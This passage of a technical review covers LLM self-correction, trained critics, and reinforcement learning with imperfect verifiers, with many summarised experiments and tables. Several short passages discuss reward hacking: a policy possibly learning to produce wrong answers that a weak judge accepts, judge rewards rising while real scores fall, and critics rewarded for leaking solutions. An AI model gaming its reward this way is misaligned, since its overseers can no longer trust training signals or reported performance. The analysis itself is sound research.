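When Huang and colleagues ran their experiments, self-correction usually meant sending the model a second prompt. Reasoning models now check their work and backtrack before they give a first answer. Accuracy fell when Phan and colleagues subtracted the critique vector, which suggests that this internal checking helps models reach correct answers. The strong claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date, but a separate round of self-critique may now find fewer errors.

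Results from stronger models are consistent with this. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the open-ended BBEH problems only from 80.9% to 82.3%. It corrected wrong answers to 1.8% of the problems and made correct answers wrong on 0.4%. Some of the reasoning models that Zhang tested gained much more, but they started from lower accuracy.

Reasoning models also seem to spoil fewer correct answers, though high initial accuracy can cancel out this advantage. Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly at first. On revision it repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of the correct ones (about 2.5%), a net loss of four. About half of its first reasoning traces hit the length limit unfinished, so some of the repairs may have come from extra reasoning time.

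## Revising an answer with another model's critique

When a second model writes the critique, the generator doesn't have to find its own mistakes. This should help most when the critic is stronger than the generator or makes different errors. Yet in JETTS, revising with a judge's critiques did no better than picking the best of ten answers, possibly because a useful critique requires more than knowing that an answer is wrong.

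### Detecting, locating and advising

In the earlier solution that counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, a critic detects the error if it rejects the answer, locates it if it points to the step that counts 1 as a prime, and gives useful advice if it recommends removing 1 and adding again. A critic that solves the problem itself and gets 77 can reject 78 without reading the solution, so it may be unable to locate the mistake. A critic could also point to the list of primes as the faulty step without being able to identify which number to remove.

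A critic's verdicts determine which answers the generator revises, while locating the error and giving advice mainly affect the repair rate.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured what each kind of information adds. They took strong answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a language model insert an error into each. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the answers, and a stronger model judged whether they had fixed the errors.

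| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini-3-Flash (%) | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Each level of detail helped both models. For Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the total gain came from adding an explanation of how to fix the error to a critique that already described it. The two middle rows each use a smaller sample of 400 answers, so differences of a few points are uncertain. As in the experiments by Phan and colleagues, the inserted errors may also be easier to fix than a model's own.

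Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so the critic could not raise a false alarm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows how harmful false alarms can be. When the researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, telling the model only that its answer is wrong helps on average only if the answer is more than roughly 80% likely to be wrong.

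### Changing the size of the critic

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) split self-refinement into three stages. A generator writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and a refiner rewrites it using the comments. The researchers changed the size of the model at one stage while keeping the largest model at the other two. Their main experiments used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

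The five tasks were to schedule meetings under time and travel constraints, summarise news articles, solve logic puzzles, speed up programs without breaking them, and write a missing sentence for a story. The first three numerical columns below give the difference between the best and worst results when one stage's model size changes. The last column gives the average gain, across the six generator sizes, from adding the 0.6-billion-parameter critic to a system without one. Each task has its own measure, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

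| Task | Generator size | Critic size | Refiner size | Smallest critic against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | +9.7 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | +4.6 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | +8.0 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | +9.0 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | +3.7 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the refiner's size mattered most. With four Gemma 3 models, the critic's size again mattered least on all five tasks, but the generator's size mattered more than the refiner's on three. Still, the critic's size made a nine-point difference on meeting planning, which is not negligible. That task gives no credit for a schedule with even one violation, which may be why a more thorough critic helped. In one example, the smallest critic flagged a meeting that was too short, while the largest also flagged another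 that fell outside the person's available hours. A refiner that fixed only the first error would still have received no credit.

Even the smallest critic beat having no critic on all five tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra computation can't explain the whole benefit, because the refiner makes another attempt with or without a critic. But producing the critique takes an extra model call, and they did not test replacing the critique with text of similar length but no useful criticism. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the extra call.

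To find out why the critic's size mattered so little, the researchers rated critiques from the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics on a five-point scale. A score of 5 meant correct and complete, 4 meant correct with omissions, 3 meant imperfect but not misleading, and lower scores meant misleading. On logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques and 70% of the largest critic's scored at least 3. When the largest critic was right, the smallest was usually not misleading, though it missed more errors.

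These ratings limit what the experiment can show about error detection. It used critic size as a stand-in for detection accuracy, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often each critic flagged wrong and correct answers. If the critics detected errors about equally well, we would expect a flat result even if detection matters a great deal. If the large critic detected many more errors, the refiner must have made little use of the extra information. The ratings suggest that both explanations are partly right. The experiment also allowed only one revision and 700 tokens of output per stage, which left a large critic little room to reason.

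A weak refiner can make an answer worse even when the critique is good. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size, the revised answers were worse than the 32-billion-parameter generator's first answers. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures by the smallest refiner when the largest model was both generator and critic. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner changed parts of the answer that were already correct. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the largest refiner had ignored, which suggests that a strong refiner can partly make up for a bad critique.

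A strong model may solve the problem again once someone challenges its answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested this with language models playing students with particular misconceptions. Models that could solve the problem unaided corrected themselves at similarly high rates whether or not the feedback addressed the misconception. The setting is unusual, but the result could help explain why critic size makes little difference when the refiner is strong.

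### Feedback written with the correct answer in hand

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calls feedback quality the main bottleneck, citing a study in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning. If feedback quality were the only bottleneck, models given very good feedback should correct almost all their errors.

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with extended reasoning, corrected their wrong answers using another model's feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback without revealing the answer. The original model then tried again, up to ten times. The models revised only wrong answers, so there were no false alarms.

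All five models stopped improving before they reached their target accuracy, the accuracy they would have had if they had made full use of the feedback. The best models ended 15–25% below it on AIME 2024, or roughly five to seven of the 30 problems, and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

But better feedback still made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues found that, compared with feedback that only marked the answer wrong, these detailed critiques raised Llama-4-Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points on AIME, to 73.3%, and by 10.6 points on GPQA, to 96.5%. The generator was told that its answer was wrong in both conditions, so the gains came from information about where the error was and how to fix it, not from better detection.

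The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks because each question has only four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right within four attempts. Instead, the models often returned to the same one or two options. Switching to a multi-turn conversation helped little, as did sampling more random answers. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed worked better but did not close the gap.

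To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that remained unsolved. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. For Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, o4-mini attributed between 63% and 100% of the remaining failures, depending on the benchmark, to "feedback resistance", in which Claude did not apply clear and accurate feedback. It attributed up to 31% to faulty feedback.

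Some of these failures may reflect inability rather than resistance to feedback, since a model can understand its mistake and still be unable to correct it. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers as if they were written in base 16, and none scored above 20% even after ten rounds. Most likely they could not carry out the procedure reliably.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the models' resistance to feedback. The models were not noticeably more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps or on questions about well-known people and things. Different models mostly got stuck on different questions. When asked whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, so their answers did not indicate whether they would use it.

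Confidence was the one good predictor. The researchers sampled 50 answers after giving feedback and calculated the semantic entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability the model gives to answer i. H is zero if every sample gives the same answer and rises as the answers become more varied. At low entropy, models corrected almost none of their errors, and at high entropy they corrected about 40–80%. However, this relationship is partly built in. The researchers measured entropy after giving the feedback, so a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer automatically has both low entropy and no improvement.

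Newer models seem to make better use of feedback, but still not full use. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, Gemini-3-Flash left only 4.4% of errors unfixed when it received an explanation of how to fix them. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that eight modern reasoning models improved by 5.6% on average with their own feedback and by 11.1% with feedback from an answer check or running code. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over several rounds of execution feedback, while two models without extended reasoning often stopped improving after one or two.

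More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved up to 68% of planning puzzles with suggestions, the best result of any model tested. But with one prompt style, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed. None of these newer experiments repeats Jiang and colleagues' comparison with a target accuracy, so they don't show how much of the original gap remains.

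Revision attempts also use computation that could go toward generating new answers. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared revising with feedback to sampling new programs, using small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems where none of their earlier programs had passed the tests. No type of feedback tested beat sampling new programs when both methods had the same output limit.

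### Rewarding critics for successful revisions

If accurate verdicts do not guarantee useful advice, developers can reward a critic for the revisions its critiques produce. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first tried this without rewarding correct verdicts. Rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was correct made it too cautious. It kept the generator from spoiling correct answers but did little to fix wrong ones. Another reward, which gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a correct one, made the critic too aggressive. It repaired more answers but did not reduce the number of correct ones it spoiled. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

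To address this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict is right. A penalty also keeps it close to the first-stage critic so that it doesn't lose its ability to judge answers.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. CTRL, an earlier method that Xi and colleagues used as a baseline, rewards only the outcome of revision.

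| Critic training | MATH: verdicts right (%) | MATH: accuracy after revision (%) | AQuA: verdicts right (%) | AQuA: accuracy after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9 | – | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | 66.5 | 44.2 | 62.0 | 46.5 |
| First stage only | 78.7 | 45.9 | 68.2 | 54.7 |
| CTRL | 69.3 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 53.5 |
| Both stages | 82.8 | 48.6 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training the critic to detect errors was clearly not enough. The first stage raised the share of correct verdicts by 12 points but raised accuracy after revision by only 1.7 points. The second stage added only four points to the share of correct verdicts but 2.7 points to accuracy. CTRL led to slightly higher accuracy than the first-stage critic, even though its verdicts were correct nine points less often. On AQuA, by contrast, the first stage produced about 80% of the total accuracy gain over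 fine-tuning. That test has only 254 questions, so the second stage's two-point gain amounts to about five questions.

Repeating both stages raised MATH accuracy again, to 51.0%. The critic trained in both stages received more training than the one trained only in the first, which may account for part of its advantage. When the researchers used an answer key to select which answers to revise, the critic trained in both stages still led to better answers than the baseline critics did. Its critiques must therefore have been more useful for fixing errors, in addition to giving better verdicts.

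Xi and colleagues had also trained the generator to follow critiques faithfully. This probably reduced the resistance that Jiang and colleagues observed, so the same critics might be less helpful to a generator without this training.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began *RefCritic* by fine-tuning a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B. Its verdict accuracy on AIME 2025 answers rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the answers' accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning and gave vague advice.

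This example is weaker evidence than it seems. The generator was right only 14.4% of the time. If the test answers were right at the same rate, a critic that rejected all of them would have been about 86% accurate. The fine-tuned critic may mainly have learned to reject more answers. Many of the problems were also probably too hard for the generator to solve, even with good advice.

RefCritic then uses reinforcement learning. The critic receives a reward for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer, it also receives a second reward equal to the share of eight revisions that are correct. Tang and colleagues trained the critic for 600 steps with only the verdict reward, then for 300 steps with both. They also continued the verdict-only training for comparison.

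| Critic training | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward only, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Here, training on verdicts alone produced at least about three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning on all three benchmarks. For a stronger critic and generator based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, adding the revision reward changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points, even with 300 more training steps.

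Training critics to give correct verdicts produced useless critiques under fine-tuning and fairly useful ones under reinforcement learning. Longer critiques probably explain the difference. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the extra checking probably made it better at finding errors as well as judging answers. Its ProcessBench score rose from 49.7 to 68.0, and the DeepSeek critic's rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Neither critic was trained on labelled steps.

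Rewarding a critic for successful revisions can also encourage it to give away the answer, since a critique that includes the solution makes revision easy. Tang and colleagues removed such leaks from the fine-tuning data, but the revision reward still favors any critique that leads to a correct answer. A critic that gives away the answer is acting as a second generator, so a fair comparison would include a baseline that submits the critic's own answer.

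In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reward a critique on tasks without an answer key by how often a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, the generator writes five revisions for each critique, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the revisions with the original. The reward does not depend on whether the critic correctly detected an error.

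Yu and colleagues compared training critics on revisions with training them on a judge's direct choices between critiques. When LLaMA-2-7B wrote the critiques before either kind of training, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer 70.8% of the time. Training on direct choices raised this to 72.3%, and training on revisions raised it to 81.1%. For LLaMA-3-8B, training on direct choices lowered the figure from 75.8% to 72.9%, while training on revisions raised it to 84.3%. These results suggest that a critique that looks better to a judge does not always produce a better revision.

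Preferences are an uncertain measure of whether a revision fixed an error. When Gemini-3-Flash fixed an inserted error with feedback but not without it, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini-3.1-Pro, acting as the judge, preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. It often favoured the other answer for its style or called the two a tie. Yu and colleagues also report higher accuracy than both alternatives on ten benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and programming, which is better evidence that their critics helped correct errors.

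In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) train a model to score an answer, explain the score, make a specific suggestion and revise the answer. They report that 73% of revisions were better than the original and 93% were at least as good. But GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and graded the revisions, so these figures may partly reflect how well the model learned GPT-5's preferences.

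## Training on right-or-wrong verdicts

In training, the generator, or policy, learns from thousands of verdicts, so their average effect on it matters more than any single verdict. Random mistakes don't change the direction of that effect as long as the verifier is better than chance.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to every answer it rejects. As before, t is its true acceptance rate, f is its false acceptance rate, and the Youden index J is t − f. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so

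average reward = f + (t − f)c = f + Jc.

GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the group. Every answer's average reward includes the same f, so f cancels, leaving J × (c − the share of the group that is correct). A perfect verifier would leave the same expression without the J, so random errors shrink the signal by a factor of J. Errors are "random" here if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the question or how the answer is written.

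GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the verifier accepts a share s of all answers, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). In a large group, the average advantage of correct answers therefore exceeds that of wrong answers by

J / √(s(1 − s)).

In the earlier example, a policy answered the primes question correctly 25% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the gap is 2.31, the distance between the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 calculated there. With a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, s is 0.375 and the gap is 1.45. Although the judge's J is 0.70, its gap is only 63% of the perfect verifier's because its errors also make the rewards more spread out.

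Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a law of motion for training. If w is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, then w falls at a speed proportional to

J / √(s(1 − s)) × w²(1 − w)².

When J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. When J is zero, their share drifts only by chance, depending on which answers the policy samples. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Zhou and colleagues found judges with a negative J on hard questions with few options.

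The last factor is zero when w is 0 or 1, so the policy learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right. It learns fastest from questions it gets right about half the time.

### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

In this model, a noisy verifier with a positive J eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect one, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

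That estimate is too optimistic late in training. Once nearly all the policy's answers are correct, most of a noisy verifier's rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence of a real error. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, each further tenfold cut in errors then takes about three times as long as the previous one with a perfect verifier, but ten times as long with one that rejects some correct answers. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers but never rejects a correct one keeps the faster rate.

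Real training also has a budget. If it stops before the noisy run has caught up, the delay becomes a loss of accuracy.

More training can't recover the loss if the algorithm penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Many algorithms base this penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance, and a lower J weakens only the effect of the rewards. Suppose the starting model is right 30% of the time, and the penalty is just strong enough that training with a perfect verifier raises this to 90%. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a verifier that misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones (J = 0.5) raises it to only about 75%, however long the training lasts.

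This helps explain why some experiments find large losses from random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe one, *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, in which randomly flipping verdicts lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points, so the noise did not cause the whole loss.

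### Experiments with injected noise

To test their predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests, treated the results as the truth, and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight programs and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run. The table shows how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt after training. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

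| J | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) | Solved after training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every row. The model learned something even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. A J of 0.7 reduced the gain by more than a quarter, and a J of 0.3 reduced it by more than half. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verifiers would have caught up.

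The collapse in the last row is surprisingly complete for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer and longer responses. Responses that hit the length limit got no reward even if they were on the right track, which would have lowered the true J further.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than wrongful rejections. Rad and colleagues say this fits their predicted rates of convergence, but those rates favour the lenient verifier, which never rejects a correct answer, and it did worse. The standard deviation offers a better explanation. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the strict verifier accepts only 4% of programs, so each acceptance stands out, while the lenient one accepts 74%. By the formula for large groups, the strict verifier's signal is 2.3 times as strong as the lenient one's. With groups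 of eight, the ratio is only about 1.25, because 73% of the strict verifier's groups contain no accepted program and so provide no training signal.

On problems that the model solves more than half the time, the same calculation favours the lenient verifier. If this is right, false acceptances do more harm on hard problems and wrongful rejections do more harm on easy ones, so it would help a developer to know the two error rates separately as well as J.

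Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much greater tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with three unit tests per problem and 16 programs per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. They chose new groups at each step, so no problem's results were permanently reversed. The scores below are averages over two evaluations late in training, using correct test results on 90 held-out problems. The model scored 0.487 before training.

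| Groups reversed (%) | J | Score | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With a J of 0.4, the model kept about 95% of the gain from training, whereas Rad and colleagues' model kept less than half at 0.3. The most likely reason is that the noise-free runs had stopped improving by the end, which gave the noisy ones time to catch up.

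The structure of the noise probably also helped. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average signal is still J times the original. A group in which every program passes every test still gives no signal, because after the reversal every program fails. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual programs, at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 without noise. Reversing individual test results gave 0.852. Both kinds of noise create false contrasts within a group, even when all the programs are equally good. (These last two settings had only two runs each.)

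Real verifiers fall in between. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although some of that correlation may reflect how hard the question was.

Part of the tolerance comes from a penalty that was never reversed. Plesner and colleagues always deducted 0.25 when a response contained no code block. Early responses often ran out of space before reaching any code, so the model could improve a good deal just by learning to finish. Even with half the groups reversed, its score peaked at 0.599 on average before falling. In their test on graduate-level science questions, noise of 5% and 30% made no visible difference, but training added only six points in total and each setting had a single run.

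*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025) found similar tolerance of noise in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. The starting score is so low that much of the rise probably came from learning to present answers properly, which is easy to learn from a noisy signal.

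In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed, although the resulting J of 0.4 should have just slowed its learning. The model may be unstable even without noise, since its score in Plesner and colleagues' noise-free run peaked at 0.658 and fell to 0.505 by the end.

### Are false acceptances worse than wrongful rejections?

Gupta and Joshi note that researchers give conflicting advice about which verifier to choose. Some recommend the one with the highest J. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the view that precision should come first, meaning that a verifier should avoid accepting wrong answers even if it rejects more correct ones. In the latest version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say their data can't support such a preference.

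The experiment couldn't have found a difference between the two kinds of error, even a large one, because of how they injected the noise. For each group of programs, one coin toss determined whether to mark every passed test as failed, and another whether to mark every failed test as passed. If only the first happens, every program gets 0, and if only the second happens, every program gets 1. The rewards are equal in both cases, so the model learns nothing from that group. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged, apart from the penalty for missing code.

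That leaves Rad and colleagues' comparison at a J of 0.3 as the better evidence. It favours precision by only 1.4 points. It also used only one model, and most of the problems were too hard for that model.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

An answer key can also be wrong, and then the verifier makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. The effect depends on which wrong answer is in the key. If the key to the primes question is 4,016, no attempt will match it, so the verifier rejects everything and the policy learns nothing from the question. But if the key is 78, the verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards the policy's most common mistake. J is then negative for that question, and could be as low as −1.

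Zhu and Kang tested the second case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) by replacing correct labels in mathematics problems with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. After such training, the model was also less likely than the untrained one to find a correct answer in several attempts.

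The title overstates the result, since 1.5 points is not a large loss. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, while Plesner and colleagues saw little change until they reversed more than 30% of groups. The two findings are compatible because when a study draws its noise afresh each time, every question still has a positive J on average, and the mistakes cancel out over repeated attempts. A fixed wrong label pushes the policy the wrong way on the same question every time, even if J is high on average across the dataset.

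Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that adjusts the policy's updates using an estimate of how often the verifier rejects correct answers. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the adjustment raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. On Zhu and Kang's labels, the adjustment failed even with the true error rates, because an average rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong labels. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

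Wrong labels are probably common. In a sample of data for training models to write database queries, 62% of the items had annotation errors. Correct answers can also be marked wrong. When Zhu and Kang collected the model's "wrong" answers, 16.4% were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. An experiment that unknowingly includes these correct answers in its noise will understate the harm of wrong labels.

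### Replacing one real verifier with a better one

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a large set of mathematics problems with five verifiers, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. The verifiers' accuracy on VerifyBench was 61.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, 67.0% for Math-Verify, 81.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, 92.0% for Qwen3-4B and 94.8% for gpt-oss-20b. The two most accurate verifiers clearly improved the model on three mathematics benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi note that the judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than it started.

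This result seems to conflict with the theory. An accuracy of 81.1% on VerifyBench means a J of 0.62, and a verifier with random errors at that level should still train the model well. The judge may have been much less accurate on this model's answers than on the benchmark's. Or its errors may not have been random, and the model may have learned to write the kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts.

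Plesner and colleagues saw signs of the same thing when they replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was less often right when it accepted a result. Plesner and colleagues used each judge in only one training run and evaluated it on programs written by the model it was training, so the comparison doesn't isolate which property of the smaller judge caused the worse result.

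Yan and colleagues also tested verifiers in a setting where the trained model could not adapt to them. A separate model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, a verifier filtered them, and Llama-3.1-8B learned by imitating the solutions that passed. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave better results than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73.1% on VerifyBench. So accuracy seems to matter even without a feedback loop, although other differences between the verifiers could also explain the result.

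The gains are smaller when the baseline is a rule-based checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer. *xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of trained verifiers and reported that all but the smallest classified answers better than every other method it tested, including GPT-4o. On VerifyBench, the versions that Yan and colleagues tested scored between 82.5% and 92.0%, well above Math-Verify. Yet using xVerify as the reward added only 0.8 points.

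Much of this is probably because the policy learned to put its final answer in the box notation that Math-Verify looks for. Many of the answers that Math-Verify would have wrongly rejected then no longer appeared in training, so xVerify's ability to recognise them made little difference. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't show this effect. Math-Verify also loses many of its VerifyBench points on free-text and multiple-choice answers, which matter less in a dataset of mathematics problems.

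TinyV uses less compute. It keeps the rule-based checker and runs a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on answers the checker rejects, so it can recover correct answers but can't overturn mistaken acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more training time. Wrongful rejections slowed early learning and also lowered the final score, which in one comparison was 51.8 without the recovered answers and 54.5 with them. A similar hybrid, which also uses a model to check the rule's rejections, gained 2.3 points with 26% more training time.

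A rule's wrongful rejections are unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. If a checker can't parse a certain kind of answer, it rejects every correct answer to some questions, and J for those questions is zero. More training doesn't help on those questions, which may be why TinyV's gain didn't disappear by the end of training. The TinyV paper doesn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers, so the model's net effect on J is unknown.

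### Leaky unit tests

Unit tests have the opposite fault of accepting wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, and chose the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps in each of ten runs. Five runs based rewards on the original tests, about three per problem, and five used the extended tests, about 105 per problem. Zhang then scored the trained models on held-out problems with the extended tests.

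The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On held-out problems, the model trained with the better tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +0.7. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any difference under 1.5 points as negligible. The result held in two other families of small models.

Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extended ones, and confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong. Running a few of the untrained model's programs through both sets of tests before training predicted quite well which problems would leak undeserved rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80).

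The leaks did little harm because the policy didn't learn to exploit them. The share of undeserved rewards was already at its long-run level in the first few steps. The wrong programs that earned these rewards were genuine attempts that contained a mistake. The untrained models had already been writing them, and training didn't make them more common.

This can be reconciled with Zhu and Kang's result because a weak test, although it also makes the same mistake every time, still accepts correct programs. On the leakiest problems, it accepts nearly everything and J falls towards zero, so training puts little pressure on the policy to fix its bugs but doesn't push it away from correct code. A wrong label makes J negative, which does push it away. Leaks also affected only a minority of wrong programs. If the tests accept nearly all correct programs, the acceptance rate of about 15% given earlier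 for MBPP would leave the average J at about 0.85 or higher.

Zhang stresses that the finding may not extend to larger models or longer training. A stronger policy has more ways to find what a weak test misses. After training on leaky rewards, the main model also improved less on the kinds of held-out problem with leaky tests, which hints at harm. But this result was exploratory, and the other two families didn't clearly reproduce it.

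### Gains from random rewards

All these experiments are based on the assumption that a model improves because its rewards carry information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, casts doubt on this. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so under this assumption it should not have improved the model.

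The effect was mostly confined to one family of models and to older benchmarks. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

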